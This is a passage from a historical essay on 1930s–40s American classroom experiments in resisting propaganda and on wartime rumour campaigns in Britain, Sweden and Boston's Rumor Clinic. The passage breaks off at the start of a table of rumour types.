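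Many schools were already moving away from propaganda analysis. Sproule describes teachers looking for ways to teach critical thinking without confronting powerful persuaders directly. By 1942, exercises in relating premises to conclusions, often in invented or non-political situations, had largely replaced lessons about who was behind the news and what they wanted.

Teachers College put Miller on leave in 1943 and never brought him back. In 1948 it dismissed him, citing departmental restructuring, and he lost his salary and his Columbia apartment. By then he had also drawn criticism for helping to design lessons against prejudice for the schools of Springfield, Massachusetts. He told the *New York Times* that the college had violated academic freedom, and hired a lawyer to seek $100,000 in damages. William Russell, the dean, sent the university's provost a thirteen-page defence of the decision,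 which seems to have satisfied the administration.

Schiffrin regards the dismissal as political. Russell's letters suggest that he disliked Miller's work and had been encouraging him to look for another job since 1939. In 1949 Russell proposed a Columbia programme of "Education for Americanism" to counter Soviet agents in schools and unions. But the college had financial troubles and laid off other staff, and some of the correspondence after Miller's departure is missing from Columbia's archive, so Russell's motives must partly be inferred.

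## Classroom experiments on propaganda lessons, 1932–1944

Miller claimed that propaganda analysis would "immunize" students, and several American researchers ran classroom studies that bear on this claim. Not every psychologist expected such teaching to work. In 1922 E. K. Strong spoke to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on how to control propaganda. According to Lamont, Strong doubted that educating the public about propaganda techniques would do much good, and could only suggest regulating "the use of phrases arousing emotions". Four years later Strong was advising advertisers to use the propagandist's method of arousing a desire and then presenting the product as a way to satisfy it.

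William Biddle of Teachers College, who had Goodwin Watson as a mentor, was more hopeful. His *Propaganda and Education* (1932) treated propaganda as a method of social control and argued that schools should counter it by teaching critical thinking. According to Higuchi's *Critical Thinking Education in the American Propaganda Movement* (2013), Biddle thought people matured from "autistic" thinking (not in today's diagnostic sense), in which they have no ideas of their own or do not hold on to them, through personal, family and social stages to critical thinking. He thought teachers could help by building up pupils' resistance to "organized uncritical thought". Higuchi's abstract gives a test result for a later experimenter, Arno Jewett, but none for Biddle, and Lamont presents Biddle mainly as an advocate, so neither summary shows whether his pupils became harder to influence.

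### From fair-mindedness to the Watson-Glaser test

Comparing taught and untaught pupils required a way to score them, and Watson's 1925 tests of fair-mindedness were an obvious place to start. Watson designed them for persuaders as well as teachers. Schools could use them to find out which lessons made students more open-minded, and Watson thought they could also show how well sermons, prayer meetings, pageants, posters and advertisements influenced opinion.

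In 1938 Watson and his student Edward Glaser revised the battery as the Watson-Glaser Tests of Critical Thinking. They removed two of the six original tests, expanded the others and added a new one. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis published the revised battery.

| Watson's 1925 test | What it measured | What happened to it in 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-out | How many words, such as "Bolshevik", people found distasteful enough to strike out | Removed |
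| Degree of truth | How certain people were about debatable matters, such as the success of Prohibition | Removed |
| Inference | Whether people drew only the conclusions that the facts supported | Kept, with a further test of drawing conclusions from statements |
| Moral judgments | Whether people judged similar actions alike, whoever performed them | Became two sets of paired, opposing statements, on subjects such as fair wages |
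| Arguments | Whether people could recognise a strong argument for a view they did not share | Kept |
| Generalization | Whether people accepted sweeping claims, such as ones about "all Jews" | Kept |

Watson had defined fair-mindedness as an attitude. Watson and Glaser defined critical thinking as both an attitude and an ability, but their new battery mostly measured the ability. They removed two tests that had measured how strongly people felt about words and how sure they were about disputed questions, both of which propaganda campaigns try to change. Although the Institute existed to counter persuasion, the battery it published was less able to detect persuasion than Watson's 1925 test.

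Watson and Glaser had a good reason for moving towards logic. In 1935 Victor Noll had published a test of the "scientific attitude" that asked pupils about everyday opinions. One item was whether a nation that persecuted Jews, as Germany had been doing, must be totally uncivilised. Noll had to decide which answers were scientific. When Blair later gave the test to several scientists, they disagreed with many of the published answers, so a pupil who answered as they did would have lost marks. The scientists agreed almost completely only on the section about accuracy, where pupils worked from data printed in the test. Blair published this in 1940, two years after the Watson-Glaser tests came out, but it shows the problem those tests had avoided.

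Watson and Glaser had a panel of judges decide what counted as a valid conclusion, a strong argument or an overgeneralisation. Items the judges disagreed about were rewritten until they agreed. Pupils might still meet questions about wages or prejudice, but their marks depended on whether they reasoned well, contradicted themselves or took extreme positions, not on whether they had reached a sound view. Glaser wrote in 1941 that citizens must think critically about issues on which there may be "an honest (or even a dishonest) difference of opinion", but the panel's method worked best on questions where there was no such difference.

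### Glaser's lessons in reasoning

Later in 1938, schools in New York and New Jersey tested pupils with the new tests before and after a series of lessons meant to improve critical thinking, several of which taught logic. The teachers had to read Noll's work and *Straight and Crooked Thinking* (1932), in which the psychologist Robert Thouless explained how emotion and prejudice make people vulnerable to bad arguments. Glaser reported in 1941 that the taught pupils had gained significantly more than a control group that took the same tests.

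Lamont finds this unsurprising, because the pupils had studied logic and the test was largely logic. The result was still useful, because Watson and Glaser needed evidence that lessons improved critical thinking. They had defined it as something schools could improve, whereas psychologists at the time regarded intelligence as fixed. Glaser had helped write the test, so a result from someone with less at stake would have been more persuasive.

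Lamont's account mentions no persuasive message, so the result is evidence about reasoning, not about resistance to propaganda. A pupil who can find the flaw in a printed argument may not look for one in a speech by someone they admire.

### Jewett's comparison of articles

In about 1940, Arno Jewett tested in four Minnesota high schools whether teachers could train pupils to distinguish between articles containing different amounts of propaganda. Higuchi reports that the taught pupils showed "a highly significant superiority" over the control groups. In statistics, a highly significant difference is one that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small if enough pupils take part.

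Jewett's task was a better test than asking pupils to find the trick in a passage, because pupils who had merely learned to call everything propaganda would have been no better at telling an article with a lot of it from an article with a little. The lead of the pupils who had the lessons therefore counts against the teachers' complaint that propaganda lessons produced only indiscriminate suspicion, at least when pupils had two or more texts to compare.

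But the lead is evidence that pupils got better at recognising propaganda, not at resisting it. Someone had to decide beforehand how much propaganda each article contained, and an article with very little propaganda could still be false. Pupils also knew from the task what to look for.

### Two readings of Osborn

Wayland Osborn, a doctoral student at the State University of Iowa, set out to teach resistance to propaganda, and later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the result. Osborn's dissertation, *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda*, dates from 1939, and an article with the same title appeared that year in the *Journal of Experimental Education*. The university has closed the digitised dissertation to readers until 2035, so others cite the article.

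In the late 1960s, Follman and Hernandez's *An Investigation of the Effects of Four Critical Thinking Procedures* named Osborn's and Glaser's as two "classic studies" in which pupils improved their critical thinking by analysing texts for propaganda. But in a 1942 yearbook for social studies teachers, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba had cited Osborn's study as evidence that teaching pupils about propaganda techniques had not made them any less susceptible to propaganda.

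Osborn's conclusion, quoted in *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), supports Anderson and Taba's account. Osborn accepted that critical thinking requires knowledge and intelligence, but wrote that the results strongly suggested a person could have plenty of both and still be "highly susceptible" to propaganda. Osborn would hardly have concluded this if the lessons had protected the pupils. Anderson and Taba were also writing only three years after Osborn, in a book about how to teach critical thinking, while Follman and Hernandez gave the study one sentence, without figures, in a list of successful methods.

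The two readings may have come from different outcomes. Osborn's pupils could have learned the lesson material well and still been swayed by a persuasive message. A reviewer interested in what they had learned might call that a success, but this is a guess about how the mistake arose. The results were discouraging on the question in Osborn's title, whether pupils can be taught to resist propaganda.

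It is harder to say how discouraging the result is. The sentence about knowledge and intelligence does not rule out a small protective effect, since pupils can be highly susceptible and still slightly less so than an untaught class. Neither of the later accounts gives the number of pupils, the length of the course, the subject of the test message or how far opinions moved. If there were few classes, Osborn could easily have missed a modest benefit. The experiment is good evidence against Miller's promise of immunity, but much weaker evidence that no course could help.

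### Collier's question

Rex Collier's 1944 study in the *Journal of Social Psychology* examined how propaganda affects the attitudes of people who have just critically analysed it. This should be the easiest test for a defence based on analysis, because readers don't have to apply a classroom skill to an unfamiliar message. If the message still changed their attitudes, knowing how it worked would be of little help. Otherwise, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with a new message to find out whether the defence extended beyond the one they had studied.

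Collier's design also matters for choosing classroom material, because pupils have to read a propaganda leaflet closely to analyse it, and so give it more attention than it would normally get. None of the writers who disagree about Osborn discusses Collier's findings, so those findings can't be counted for either side.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Jewett's and Glaser's lessons succeeded and Osborn's apparently did not, but Jewett measured recognition of propaganda techniques, Glaser measured reasoning, and Osborn was concerned with whether propaganda still changed what pupils thought. All three findings can be right, because a pupil can recognise a technique and still be influenced by it, and can learn to assess arguments without giving up the prejudices that a speaker appeals to.

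A later trial by Follman and Hernandez makes this explanation look a little too simple. They chose twelve schools in Hillsborough County, Florida, four for each of three populations: mainly white middle-class pupils, poorer pupils in racially mixed schools, and poorer Black pupils. Each school used one of four methods. Pupils either analysed writing for propaganda techniques, played a commercial game about propaganda, sorted examples of different kinds of thinking, or worked through a self-teaching logic textbook. In each school, one ninth-grade English class used the method while the same teacher taught another class an ordinary unit. Most courses lasted about three weeks, and pupils took a later version of the Watson-Glaser test before and after.

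Total scores on the test did not rise significantly. Scores did rise on four of its five parts, and Follman and Hernandez concluded that brief courses might improve some components of critical thinking. They printed full figures only for the part on inference, and those figures don't support this conclusion. Inference scores rose, but there was no sign that the size of the gain depended on the method a class had used, even though the comparison included classes that had used none of the methods. The pupils may have become more familiar with this sort of test, or learned something from a month of ordinary English lessons.

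The trial had only three schools for each method, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Follman and Hernandez also suspected that some of the reading was too hard for the poorer pupils. Even so, Glaser and the Florida experimenters got different results from versions of the same test, so the choice of outcome measure can't fully explain the difference. The teaching must also matter, and perhaps the pupils do too.

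The table puts the studies in order of how closely the test matched the lessons.

| Study | What pupils were taught | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett, about 1940 | To tell articles with more propaganda from articles with less | The same skill | Taught pupils well ahead of chance differences from the control groups |
| Glaser, 1941 | Critical thinking, including several lessons in logic | Mainly logic | Larger gains than the control group |
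| Follman and Hernandez, late 1960s | One of four methods, including propaganda techniques and a logic textbook | Reasoning | No significant gain in total score |
| Osborn, 1939 | To resist propaganda | Susceptibility to propaganda | Knowledgeable and intelligent pupils could still be highly susceptible |

Pupils did best when the test resembled the lessons. This is common in education, but it is a particular problem for propaganda lessons because people encounter propaganda in situations that look nothing like a classroom. However, the pattern rests on four studies that differed in place, date, teachers and materials, and the Florida trial fits it imperfectly because the pupils who used the logic textbook had studied roughly what the test covered. Establishing the pattern would have required giving the same pupils a test of recognition, a test of reasoning, and a persuasive message with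 their opinions measured before and after. None of these experiments appears to have done this.

### The National Council changes its mind

The National Council for the Social Studies was the National Education Association's department for teachers of history, civics and related subjects. Its yearbook for 1937, the year the Institute opened, was *Education Against Propaganda*, edited by Elmer Ellis. According to *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking*, the yearbook concentrated on teaching secondary pupils about propagandists' techniques, as the Institute did with its seven devices. The yearbook was the high point of the Association's early work on critical thinking.

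Five years later the Council published another yearbook, *Teaching Critical Thinking in the Social Studies*. Anderson, in the introduction, and Taba, in a chapter on evaluation, both cited Osborn and judged the earlier approach too narrow because it had not made students less susceptible to propaganda. Taba, a curriculum specialist, also objected that lessons in resisting propaganda were merely negative, since they aimed to weaken the influence of harmful outside material and did little to help students use critical thinking in their own constructive reasoning.

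Taba's second objection is about what schools are for, so it would hold even if the lessons had worked. The claim about susceptibility is an empirical one, and Osborn's experiment is too little evidence to justify abandoning a method of teaching. But Anderson and Taba were right to ask for evidence that students resisted propaganda, which the Institute had never produced.

But they had no such evidence for the broader teaching of critical thinking that they preferred. Glaser's experiment, published the year before, showed that lessons could improve reasoning on a test, not that they could help pupils resist propaganda. Osborn's conclusion was also a problem for their case. If knowledgeable and intelligent pupils could be highly susceptible to propaganda, a course that improved pupils' knowledge and reasoning might not protect them. But Osborn referred only to "commonly obtained measures"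 of knowledge and intelligence, so a better measure of critical thinking might still have identified the pupils who resisted. Someone would have had to check that measure against pupils' responses to real propaganda.

The war also made the change convenient. Lamont notes that it reduced enthusiasm for open criticism of propaganda techniques, and schools were already replacing such criticism with less political exercises in logic. This approach was known as "straight thinking", a phrase familiar from Thouless and from Edwin Clarke's *The Art of Straight Thinking* (1929). Osborn's results and the circumstances of the time both favoured the Council's change of mind, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

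The change lasted. None of the 1943 to 1947 yearbook titles listed in the National Council for the Social Studies' *A Time for Growth, a Time for War, a Time for Leadership* mentions propaganda. They cover world citizenship, differences between pupils, human relations, American history and audio-visual teaching. By 1952, after several revisions, the Watson-Glaser test had also dropped its questions about everyday beliefs and measured only reasoning skills, so teachers could not use it to learn whether pupils had changed their opinions.

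## Government campaigns against rumour in Britain and Sweden

While American teachers argued about whether pupils could learn to see through propaganda, the British government tried to stop adults from passing it on. From the autumn of 1939, the Ministry of Information, which ran wartime publicity, warned people not to discuss ships and troops where a spy might overhear. Its early warnings were gentle. Its posters for February 1940 included more than 700,000 copies of cartoons by Fougasse (the pen name of Cyril Bird), whose best-known drawings show Hitler and Goering eavesdropping on shoppers. *Careless Talk*, by the historian Fox, finds that the public mostly approved. The main complaint was about three short films in which every spy was working-class.

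The Ministry became much less gentle when German armies overran France. On 24 May its new Home Intelligence unit, which monitored the public mood, reported that rumour was becoming a serious problem. It said enemy agents might be responsible for some of it, but the evidence suggested that "idle, frightened suspicious people" passed on most of it. Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, heard that rumour had badly damaged morale during the evacuation from Dunkirk, and he ordered a stronger campaign. Lord Snell later explained the government's reasons to the House of Lords, saying that deliberate rumour-spreading was reported to have helped the Germans win in France (Hansard, 1940).

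### The Silent Column

Duff Cooper, the Minister of Information, launched the campaign in a broadcast on 11 July 1940. Newspaper advertisements the next day invited people to join "Britain's Silent Column", a play on "fifth column", the usual term for hidden enemy sympathisers. Some people in Scotland did not understand the pun and asked what the name meant.

The advertisements introduced characters such as Mr Knowall, Miss Leaky Mouth, Miss Teacup Whisper and Mr Glumpot. Readers were to keep such talk to themselves "and make others do the same". If they overheard careless talk, they should take out an old envelope and start writing down what the speaker was saying. Cooper called people who spread gloom enemies of the country, though "unintentional enemies probably". This was name calling, in the terms of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, aimed at the government's own supporters.

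The campaign treated three kinds of talk as one. A soldier who names his next posting is giving away a fact, a rumour about parachutists may be true or false, and someone who says the war will be lost is expressing an opinion. People who stopped all three kinds of talk would hear fewer claims, both true and false, but would not get better at telling them apart.

On 20 July the Ministry defended the campaign by saying that it was not against free speech and that rumours were "nearly always untrue", according to *Campaign Against Rumours* (1940), a report from London in New Zealand's *Southland Times*. Within a week the government had to confirm a rumour that the troopship *Lancastria* had sunk off France in June, which it had kept secret. Survivors had told people in Plymouth about the sinking, and a story that 3,000 men had died was going round Leeds three weeks before the announcement. The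 government announced the loss only after an American newspaper had published the news. Historians now put the number of dead at 3,000 at the very least, so the figure in the rumour was not too high.

### The trials

The government was also prosecuting people for what they said. Fox's *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw* opens with the case of an early defendant, Sidney House, a clerk at the Mansfield labour exchange. House told the police that he had heard William Joyce, the English-language broadcaster nicknamed Lord Haw-Haw, threaten on German radio that troops would occupy the local schools. The BBC transcribed these broadcasts and found no such threat. House then admitted that he had overheard the story from people passing his garden and had added Haw-Haw's name to make it more effective. In June magistrates fined him £10 for knowingly making a false statement.

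A wider regulation, dated 11 June, covered statements likely to cause "alarm and despondency", whether or not the speaker was lying. In late July the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, counted 74 cases, according to Hansard's *Restrictive Regulations*. A junior minister then cited "something like 114 cases altogether" in Hansard's *Prosecutions Review* (1940), but he was speaking from memory and may have included other offences.

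Some of the cases had little to do with rumour. A man of 74 was taken to court for saying he thought Hitler would win. Another was fined for calling the conflict "a capitalist war in defence of dividends". People in the south-east noticed that the communist *Daily Worker* was free to print the same opinion. A Yorkshire councillor was charged, apparently because he had attacked the former prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, for leaving the country unprepared. Meanwhile newspapers prominently reported a prediction that Hitler would invade on Friday 19 July, and some people changed their plans because of it. Several of them pointed out that a private citizen might go to prison for saying the same thing.

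Churchill ended the campaign on 23 July. Hansard records him telling the Commons that the idea had been well meant but had not looked "by any means so attractive" on paper, and that it had now passed into "innocuous desuetude", or harmless disuse. He said the government had no wish "to make crimes out of silly vapourings", and that the more robust members of the company could answer such talk on the spot. Churchill was in effect moving from suppression to reply, two of the three responses to propaganda that Miller had listed. He didn't mention that he had asked for a stronger campaign himself, and officials at the Ministry felt they had received a "raw deal".

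He kept the regulation, however, and asked Anderson to review the sentences. Anderson set aside about 20 cases in which the sentence had expired or the fine was small. Of the remaining 28, he shortened one prison term and reduced 12 fines, as he reported in Hansard's *Regulation 39B Revision of Penalties* (1940). He also advised chief constables to consider a warning before sending a case for prosecution. Another 47 cases went to trial between 24 July and late October, but a minister said in Hansard's *Subversive Statements Prosecutions* (1940) that the penalties were now generally much lower.

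### What people objected to

The best evidence about the public's reaction comes from the Ministry. Home Intelligence produced a secret report every day except Sunday, using telephone calls from thirteen regional offices and a network of London contacts that included doctors, clergymen, shopkeepers and trade union officials. Its director, Mary Adams, wrote the opening summary. The method was impressionistic, since the regional officers relied partly on conversations they overheard in pubs or on the way to work. But Adams had no obvious reason to exaggerate the unpopularity of her own ministry's campaign.

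The trials seem to have angered people more than the campaign's message or the request that they inform on each other. On 20 July the Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) called the prosecutions the "most serious cause of tension". Three days later the Ministry listed seven reasons for the government's fall in popularity, with the prosecutions first and the Silent Column sixth, although it did not explicitly rank them. The strongest evidence is an inquiry that the Ministry reported on 26 July. Fewer than 10% of the workers in one large aircraft factory and fewer than 5% of the people in one village had heard of the Silent Column, while the prosecutions were "a general topic of conversation".

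Those figures come from only two places, and they seem inconsistent with the report from London on 23 July of "vigorous protests from all classes" against the campaign. A village that had barely heard of the Silent Column can't have been very angry about its wording. The doctors and union officials in the London network may have read newspapers more closely than most factory workers did. People may also have attacked the campaign without remembering its name.

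People who had noticed the campaign often saw it and the trials as a single policy. The Ministry of Information wrote on 22 July that the public considered the connection "sinister". The official connection was slight, because the Director of Public Prosecutions had to approve every case under the June regulation. But a Ministry official had given evidence against House, and the Ministry had printed a leaflet about his conviction. The advice about the envelope also made the connection easy to believe, because people would have little reason to write down a neighbour's conversation unless they meant to hand in the notes.

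The anger about informing is therefore difficult to measure separately. The *Manchester Guardian* accused the Ministry of encouraging "a sort of amateur Gestapo movement", and Londoners complained that the policy was turning them into "a nation of spies". Social workers noticed more suspicion and less neighbourliness. These complaints were about the campaign's effect on relations between ordinary people, so fairer magistrates would not have resolved them.

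The message itself also drew milder objections. In early July some people in the south-east had already resented Harold Nicolson, Cooper's deputy, for talking about "shiver sisters and chatterbugs". Later reports recorded complaints that there was "too much talking at people nowadays" and that too many campaigns only told people what not to do. These complaints mostly expressed irritation, and nobody compared the campaign with the Gestapo until the courts were involved.

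In the same statement, Churchill dropped the Silent Column advertisements and ordered the review of sentences, so it is unclear which contributed more to the relief that followed. The Ministry of Information heard from Cambridge that the review had eased anxiety and from Bristol that people had welcomed the end of the campaign.

Fox also connects the anger with "Cooper's Snoopers", the newspapers' name for investigators who went door to door asking about morale for the Ministry. The *Daily Herald* exposed that survey on 25 July, after Churchill had ended the campaign. The affair prolonged the Ministry's troubles, but it could not have caused the complaints of the previous two weeks.

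In a remark recorded on 20 July, one person who had just called rumour a bad thing said, "I find myself defending it now that people are being prosecuted". This comes close to a boomerang effect, but a single remark can't show how common the reaction was. Fox argues that the campaign had a useful side effect on a larger scale, because people who protested against it described being British as being free to grumble and speak their minds, and so became clearer about what they were fighting for. The protests support this reading, but as Fox also says, people held those values before the campaign began.

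### Whether the campaign reduced rumour

Lord Snell told the House of Lords that the phrase "Silent Column" "certainly did not have the desired effect". The daily reports are more mixed, and observers in several regions thought people were talking less.

| Daily report | Signs that people talked less | Signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Londoners discouraging gossip on buses | A suggestion to put "chatter boxes" in clubs and hotels seemed childish in Belfast |
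| 16 July | Campaign and heavy penalties "having effect" in the south-east | More suspicion and unneighbourliness |
| 17 July | Leeds considered the campaign a success | Leeds warned against making people afraid of each other |
| 20 July | Rumours "largely diminished" around Newcastle | Newcastle worried by the rise in prosecutions |
| 26 July | Workers at a factory in Mitcham very careful about what they said | Rumours, fears and criticisms had affected a large share of the public |

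None of this measures the campaign's effect. Nobody counted rumours before and after it, and the Ministry advertised nationally, so no region without the campaign could serve as a comparison. Rumour might also have declined without the campaign. The Ministry of Information's *Public Opinion on the Present Crisis* (1940) had described rumour rising on 2 July, when people expected Hitler to invade at any moment. By the third week of July he had not invaded, and people had less reason to be frightened.

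If people did talk less, it may have been out of fear. "I'm afraid to open my mouth," one person said on 17 July, and workers in Mitcham became cautious whenever anybody mentioned the war. The government had wanted people to stop repeating falsehoods, but it also made them nervous of discussing the war at all, though Churchill had said he was glad for people to discuss it.

In January 1941 Mass-Observation, an independent organisation that recorded what ordinary people said and did, found that campaigns against rumour mainly affected an acutely nervous minority, while most people hardly changed their behaviour. It had already found that people assumed official appeals were meant for somebody else, such as "old dears with flannel petticoats". After July 1940 the Ministry reissued Fougasse's cartoons and replaced the Silent Column with "Keep the Enemy in the Dark". Mass-Observation preferred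 the "Keep It Dark" posters because they addressed the reader as "somebody clever, who knows things". The friendlier posters were better liked, but that does not show that they reduced gossip.

### The Swedish tiger and the rule about surrender

Sweden stayed neutral, but Germany's invasion of Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940 made the Swedish government worry about loose talk too. In 1941 the National Board of Information began a vigilance campaign with a poster by the illustrator Bertil Almqvist. It showed a tiger with blue and yellow stripes, the colours of the flag, and the words *En svensk tiger*. In Swedish, *tiger* means both the animal and "keeps silent", so the slogan means "a Swedish tiger" and also "a Swede keeps quiet". Like "Keep It Dark", it flattered people by treating them as good at keeping secrets, and it had no character mocking gossips, as the Silent Column had with Miss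 Leaky Mouth.

Sweden also restricted speech, especially in print. In March 1942 the government confiscated issues of seventeen newspapers that had described the torture of prisoners in Norway, because it feared provoking Germany. A fair comparison with Britain therefore has to include these confiscations as well as the gentle poster.

The government's more original idea was in *Om kriget kommer* ("If War Comes"), a leaflet it sent to households in 1943. The leaflet told citizens that if Sweden was attacked, any report that resistance was to end was false. This rule was a response to recent events in Norway. On the evening of the German invasion, the fascist Vidkun Quisling had declared himself head of the government on Oslo radio and called off the mobilisation, and Norwegians who heard him had to work out for themselves whether he had any authority. Swedes who had read the leaflet would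 already know to disregard such a broadcast, however official it sounded.

After the war Sweden made this kind of preparation a permanent part of its defence, under the name psychological defence. A planning board set up in 1954 prepared to keep news reaching the public in wartime and to maintain the will to resist. The government issued new editions of the leaflet during the Cold War, and a version of its advice appeared in telephone directories. The National Board of Psychological Defence took over the work in 1985 and closed at the end of 2008, when the Civil Contingencies Agency took on some of its duties.

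Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 revived official interest. In 2018 the agency sent households a new leaflet, *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* ("If Crisis or War Comes"), followed in November 2024 by an updated edition, which keeps the old rule that Sweden will never surrender and any suggestion to the contrary is false. The 2018 leaflet also listed questions for everyday use, most of them similar to the Institute's ABCs, such as who had published a piece of information, what they wanted and whether it appeared anywhere else.

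Sweden opened a separate Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022. It looks for influence operations by foreign states, advises public bodies and the media on how to respond, and tries to help the public spot them. Its remit covers foreign operations, not the opinions of Swedes, so it has no power to punish people for what they say, as British courts did in 1940.

The evidence that Sweden's measures work is weaker than the evidence for Britain's. Nobody has invaded Sweden, so the surrender rule has never been tested. For decades officials asked Swedes in surveys whether the country should resist an attack even if the outcome looked uncertain, and large majorities usually said yes. Their answers show that they were willing to fight, but not that the leaflet made them willing. The tiger is still famous in Sweden, as "Careless Talk Costs Lives" is in Britain, but people could remember a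 slogan and still gossip.

### A rule to apply or a neighbour to report

Even without a test, the surrender rule has a logical advantage over the Silent Column. It asks citizens to reject every message of just one kind, and the government has promised never to send a genuine one. As long as the government keeps that promise, citizens lose nothing by following the rule. They don't have to assess the speaker's voice or know anything about military affairs, which suits the busy outsider Lippmann described. They also don't have to write down what their neighbours say.

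However, the promise would lead people to ignore even a genuine order to stop fighting. Denmark's government gave such an order when it surrendered within hours of the German attack in 1940. Under the Swedish rule, soldiers and civilians would have ignored it, and some of them would have died. The rule commits the country in advance to keep fighting, but it doesn't help citizens find out whether an order is genuine. They can rely on the rule only if they trust the government to mean it.

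Britain had tried something similar a few weeks before the Silent Column, in a household leaflet called *If the Invader Comes*. The government told people to check that an order was genuine, and reminded them that they knew their local policemen and air-raid wardens by sight. People could apply this rule themselves, and it was more flexible than the Swedish one because it allowed for genuine orders. It would have failed if the warden had also been misled.

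Neither rule could have helped with the *Lancastria*, because the public needed to know whether a ship had sunk and only the government could confirm it. Home Intelligence had written on 16 July that the lack of detailed information about air raids was one cause of rumour, and an observer in the Leeds region blamed the government's refusal to give enough facts. The Ministry's small Anti-Lies Bureau checked rumours about Haw-Haw against BBC transcripts, including a persistent story that he had said various town hall clocks were slow. It replied personally to people who wrote in until there were too many letters. But officials were reluctant to deny such stories on the air, in case it looked as though the Germans were "getting under our skin". American newspapers were less reluctant, and from 1942 several of them printed rumours every week with the facts beside them.

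## American rumor clinics, 1942–1943

Most of these American columns copied one in Boston. The *Boston Herald* launched its "Rumor Clinic" on 1 March 1942, less than three months after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Every Sunday it printed rumors going round the city, with a correction under each.

Many accounts from the time credit the idea to Frances Sweeney, a Catholic journalist who edited a small anti-fascist newspaper. According to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, she had long been distressed by the antisemitic, anti-British and defeatist stories she heard among some of Boston's Irish, and in February she took the problem to the *Herald*. The paper called a meeting of local leaders. Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist, asked them what they had heard about the British liner *Queen Mary*, which had recently made an unexpected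 stop in Boston. They reported several false stories. In one, the army was sending Black soldiers to Europe on the ship on a suicide mission, and in another the same soldiers had mutinied. In a third, there were no Jewish soldiers on board because the army had excused them all from overseas duty. One man had heard that the ship had sunk off Boston with great loss of life.

In January, federal officials had proposed a similar plan for "rumor clinics" at universities across the country, including one in Boston under Robert Knapp, a Harvard teaching fellow and student of Allport's. According to Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip*, the plan stalled because officials did not want social scientists to have any control over information. Knapp went ahead with the *Herald* instead.

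### How the clinic worked

About 300 volunteers, called "morale wardens", listened for rumours. They included bartenders, waitresses, union representatives and insurance salesmen, who heard a lot of talk at work. *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II*, from the New England Historical Society, describes a man who offered to buy a round in a Boston saloon because his son, a soldier in Australia, had made corporal. A stranger told him that hundreds of the men sent there were already back in Boston, insane from bad food and terrible living conditions. The bartender wrote this down and sent it to the clinic.

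Readers could send in rumours too, as long as they signed their letters. By the third week the clinic had received more than it had time or space to analyse, according to a historical article that Mind Hacks quoted in *The World War Two rumour labs* (2010). Knapp ran the research from an office of the state's Committee on Public Safety. The clinic chose which rumours to answer and got the facts from officials and local experts. Three Harvard psychologists helped edit the column, which printed each rumour in italics and the answer in bold under the word "Fact", often with a few lines on why people wanted to believe the story. Laundries sent the column out with the clean washing, and factories posted it on their bulletin boards.

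One item addressed a complaint that army canteens were overcharging soldiers for cigarettes and beer. The clinic cited the Army's public relations office, which said that this was false and that canteens sold goods to soldiers at greatly reduced prices. Someone who thought the Army was cheating its soldiers would be unlikely to believe its public relations office.

Soon after the launch, Knapp told The Harvard Crimson (*Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*) that disproving every rumour was impossible and that the main aim was to make the public "rumor conscious". The clinic avoided military secrets. It followed up none of the scores of stories it had received about the *Queen Mary*, so it did not answer the rumours Allport had collected at the founding meeting. Discussing a troopship's movements could have helped the enemy, but readers might well have taken the clinic's silence as confirmation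 of the rumours.

### The Fort Devens rumour

Sweeney, one of the wardens, traced some rumours back from person to person. The New England Historical Society retells a case that *Life* magazine reported in October 1942. William Harrison, a newspaper editor, told Sweeney he had heard that American Indian soldiers at Fort Devens, an army base in Massachusetts, were killing and raping white people. Harrison had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from an artist, Lawrence Kupferman. Kupferman told Sweeney he had heard it from another artist, Giglio Dante, who had heard it in a North End bar from Tom McGowan, an official of the seamen's union. McGowan told Sweeney the story had started after a soldier from the fort complained that Indians had no sense of humour.

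She then took the rumour to an anti-fascist Italian-language newspaper, and its editor printed a refutation in a column like the *Herald*'s. This was a sensible choice because the North End was an Italian district, but nobody recorded whether the people who had heard the rumour read the correction. McGowan's explanation also deserves some doubt, since a man who has been passing on a story about rape and murder has good reason to say that it began as something harmless.

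Allport and Leo Postman studied chains like this one in the laboratory, in a 1945 paper that Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They projected a picture and described about twenty of its details to a volunteer who could not see it. That person repeated the description to a second volunteer, and so on through six or seven people. After five or six tellings, about 70% of the details were gone. People tended to keep details that fitted their expectations, and in some series the single Black man in a picture became "four" or "several".

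The Fort Devens story had passed through about as many people. If McGowan was right, little of the original remark had survived except the Indian soldiers. However, the volunteers were trying to be accurate, and Allport and Postman admitted that the experiment was unlikely to arouse fear and hatred in them. The experiment can show how a story gets shorter and more stereotyped, but it is a poor guide to how a complaint about humour becomes an accusation of murder.

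### How far the idea spread

*Reader's Digest* and *American Mercury* ran articles about the clinic, and Allport and Knapp helped people in other cities start their own. Smithsonian magazine reports that more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada started clinics. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* puts the number of new clinics at more than 50 within a year, while Atlas Obscura says only that at least a dozen were operating at one time. Women's groups, students and university clubs ran some clinics, so the totals probably depend on whether they include clinics without a newspaper. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and First Lady Eleanor Roosevelt praised the clinics.

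Oregon's state government took a sterner approach. The Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda* explains that citizens were to ask anyone who told them a rumour where it came from, tell the person to stop spreading it, and report it to the state's Rumor and Propaganda Division. The division promised to investigate, publish the "true facts" and pass relevant information to the FBI. This was closer to Britain's Silent Column than to the *Herald*, which wanted rumours from its readers and did not seek to punish the people who told them.

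### Knapp's three kinds of rumour

The articles also brought in rumours for research. Knapp sorted 1,000 of them, collected across the country in 1942, by the feeling he thought each expressed.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
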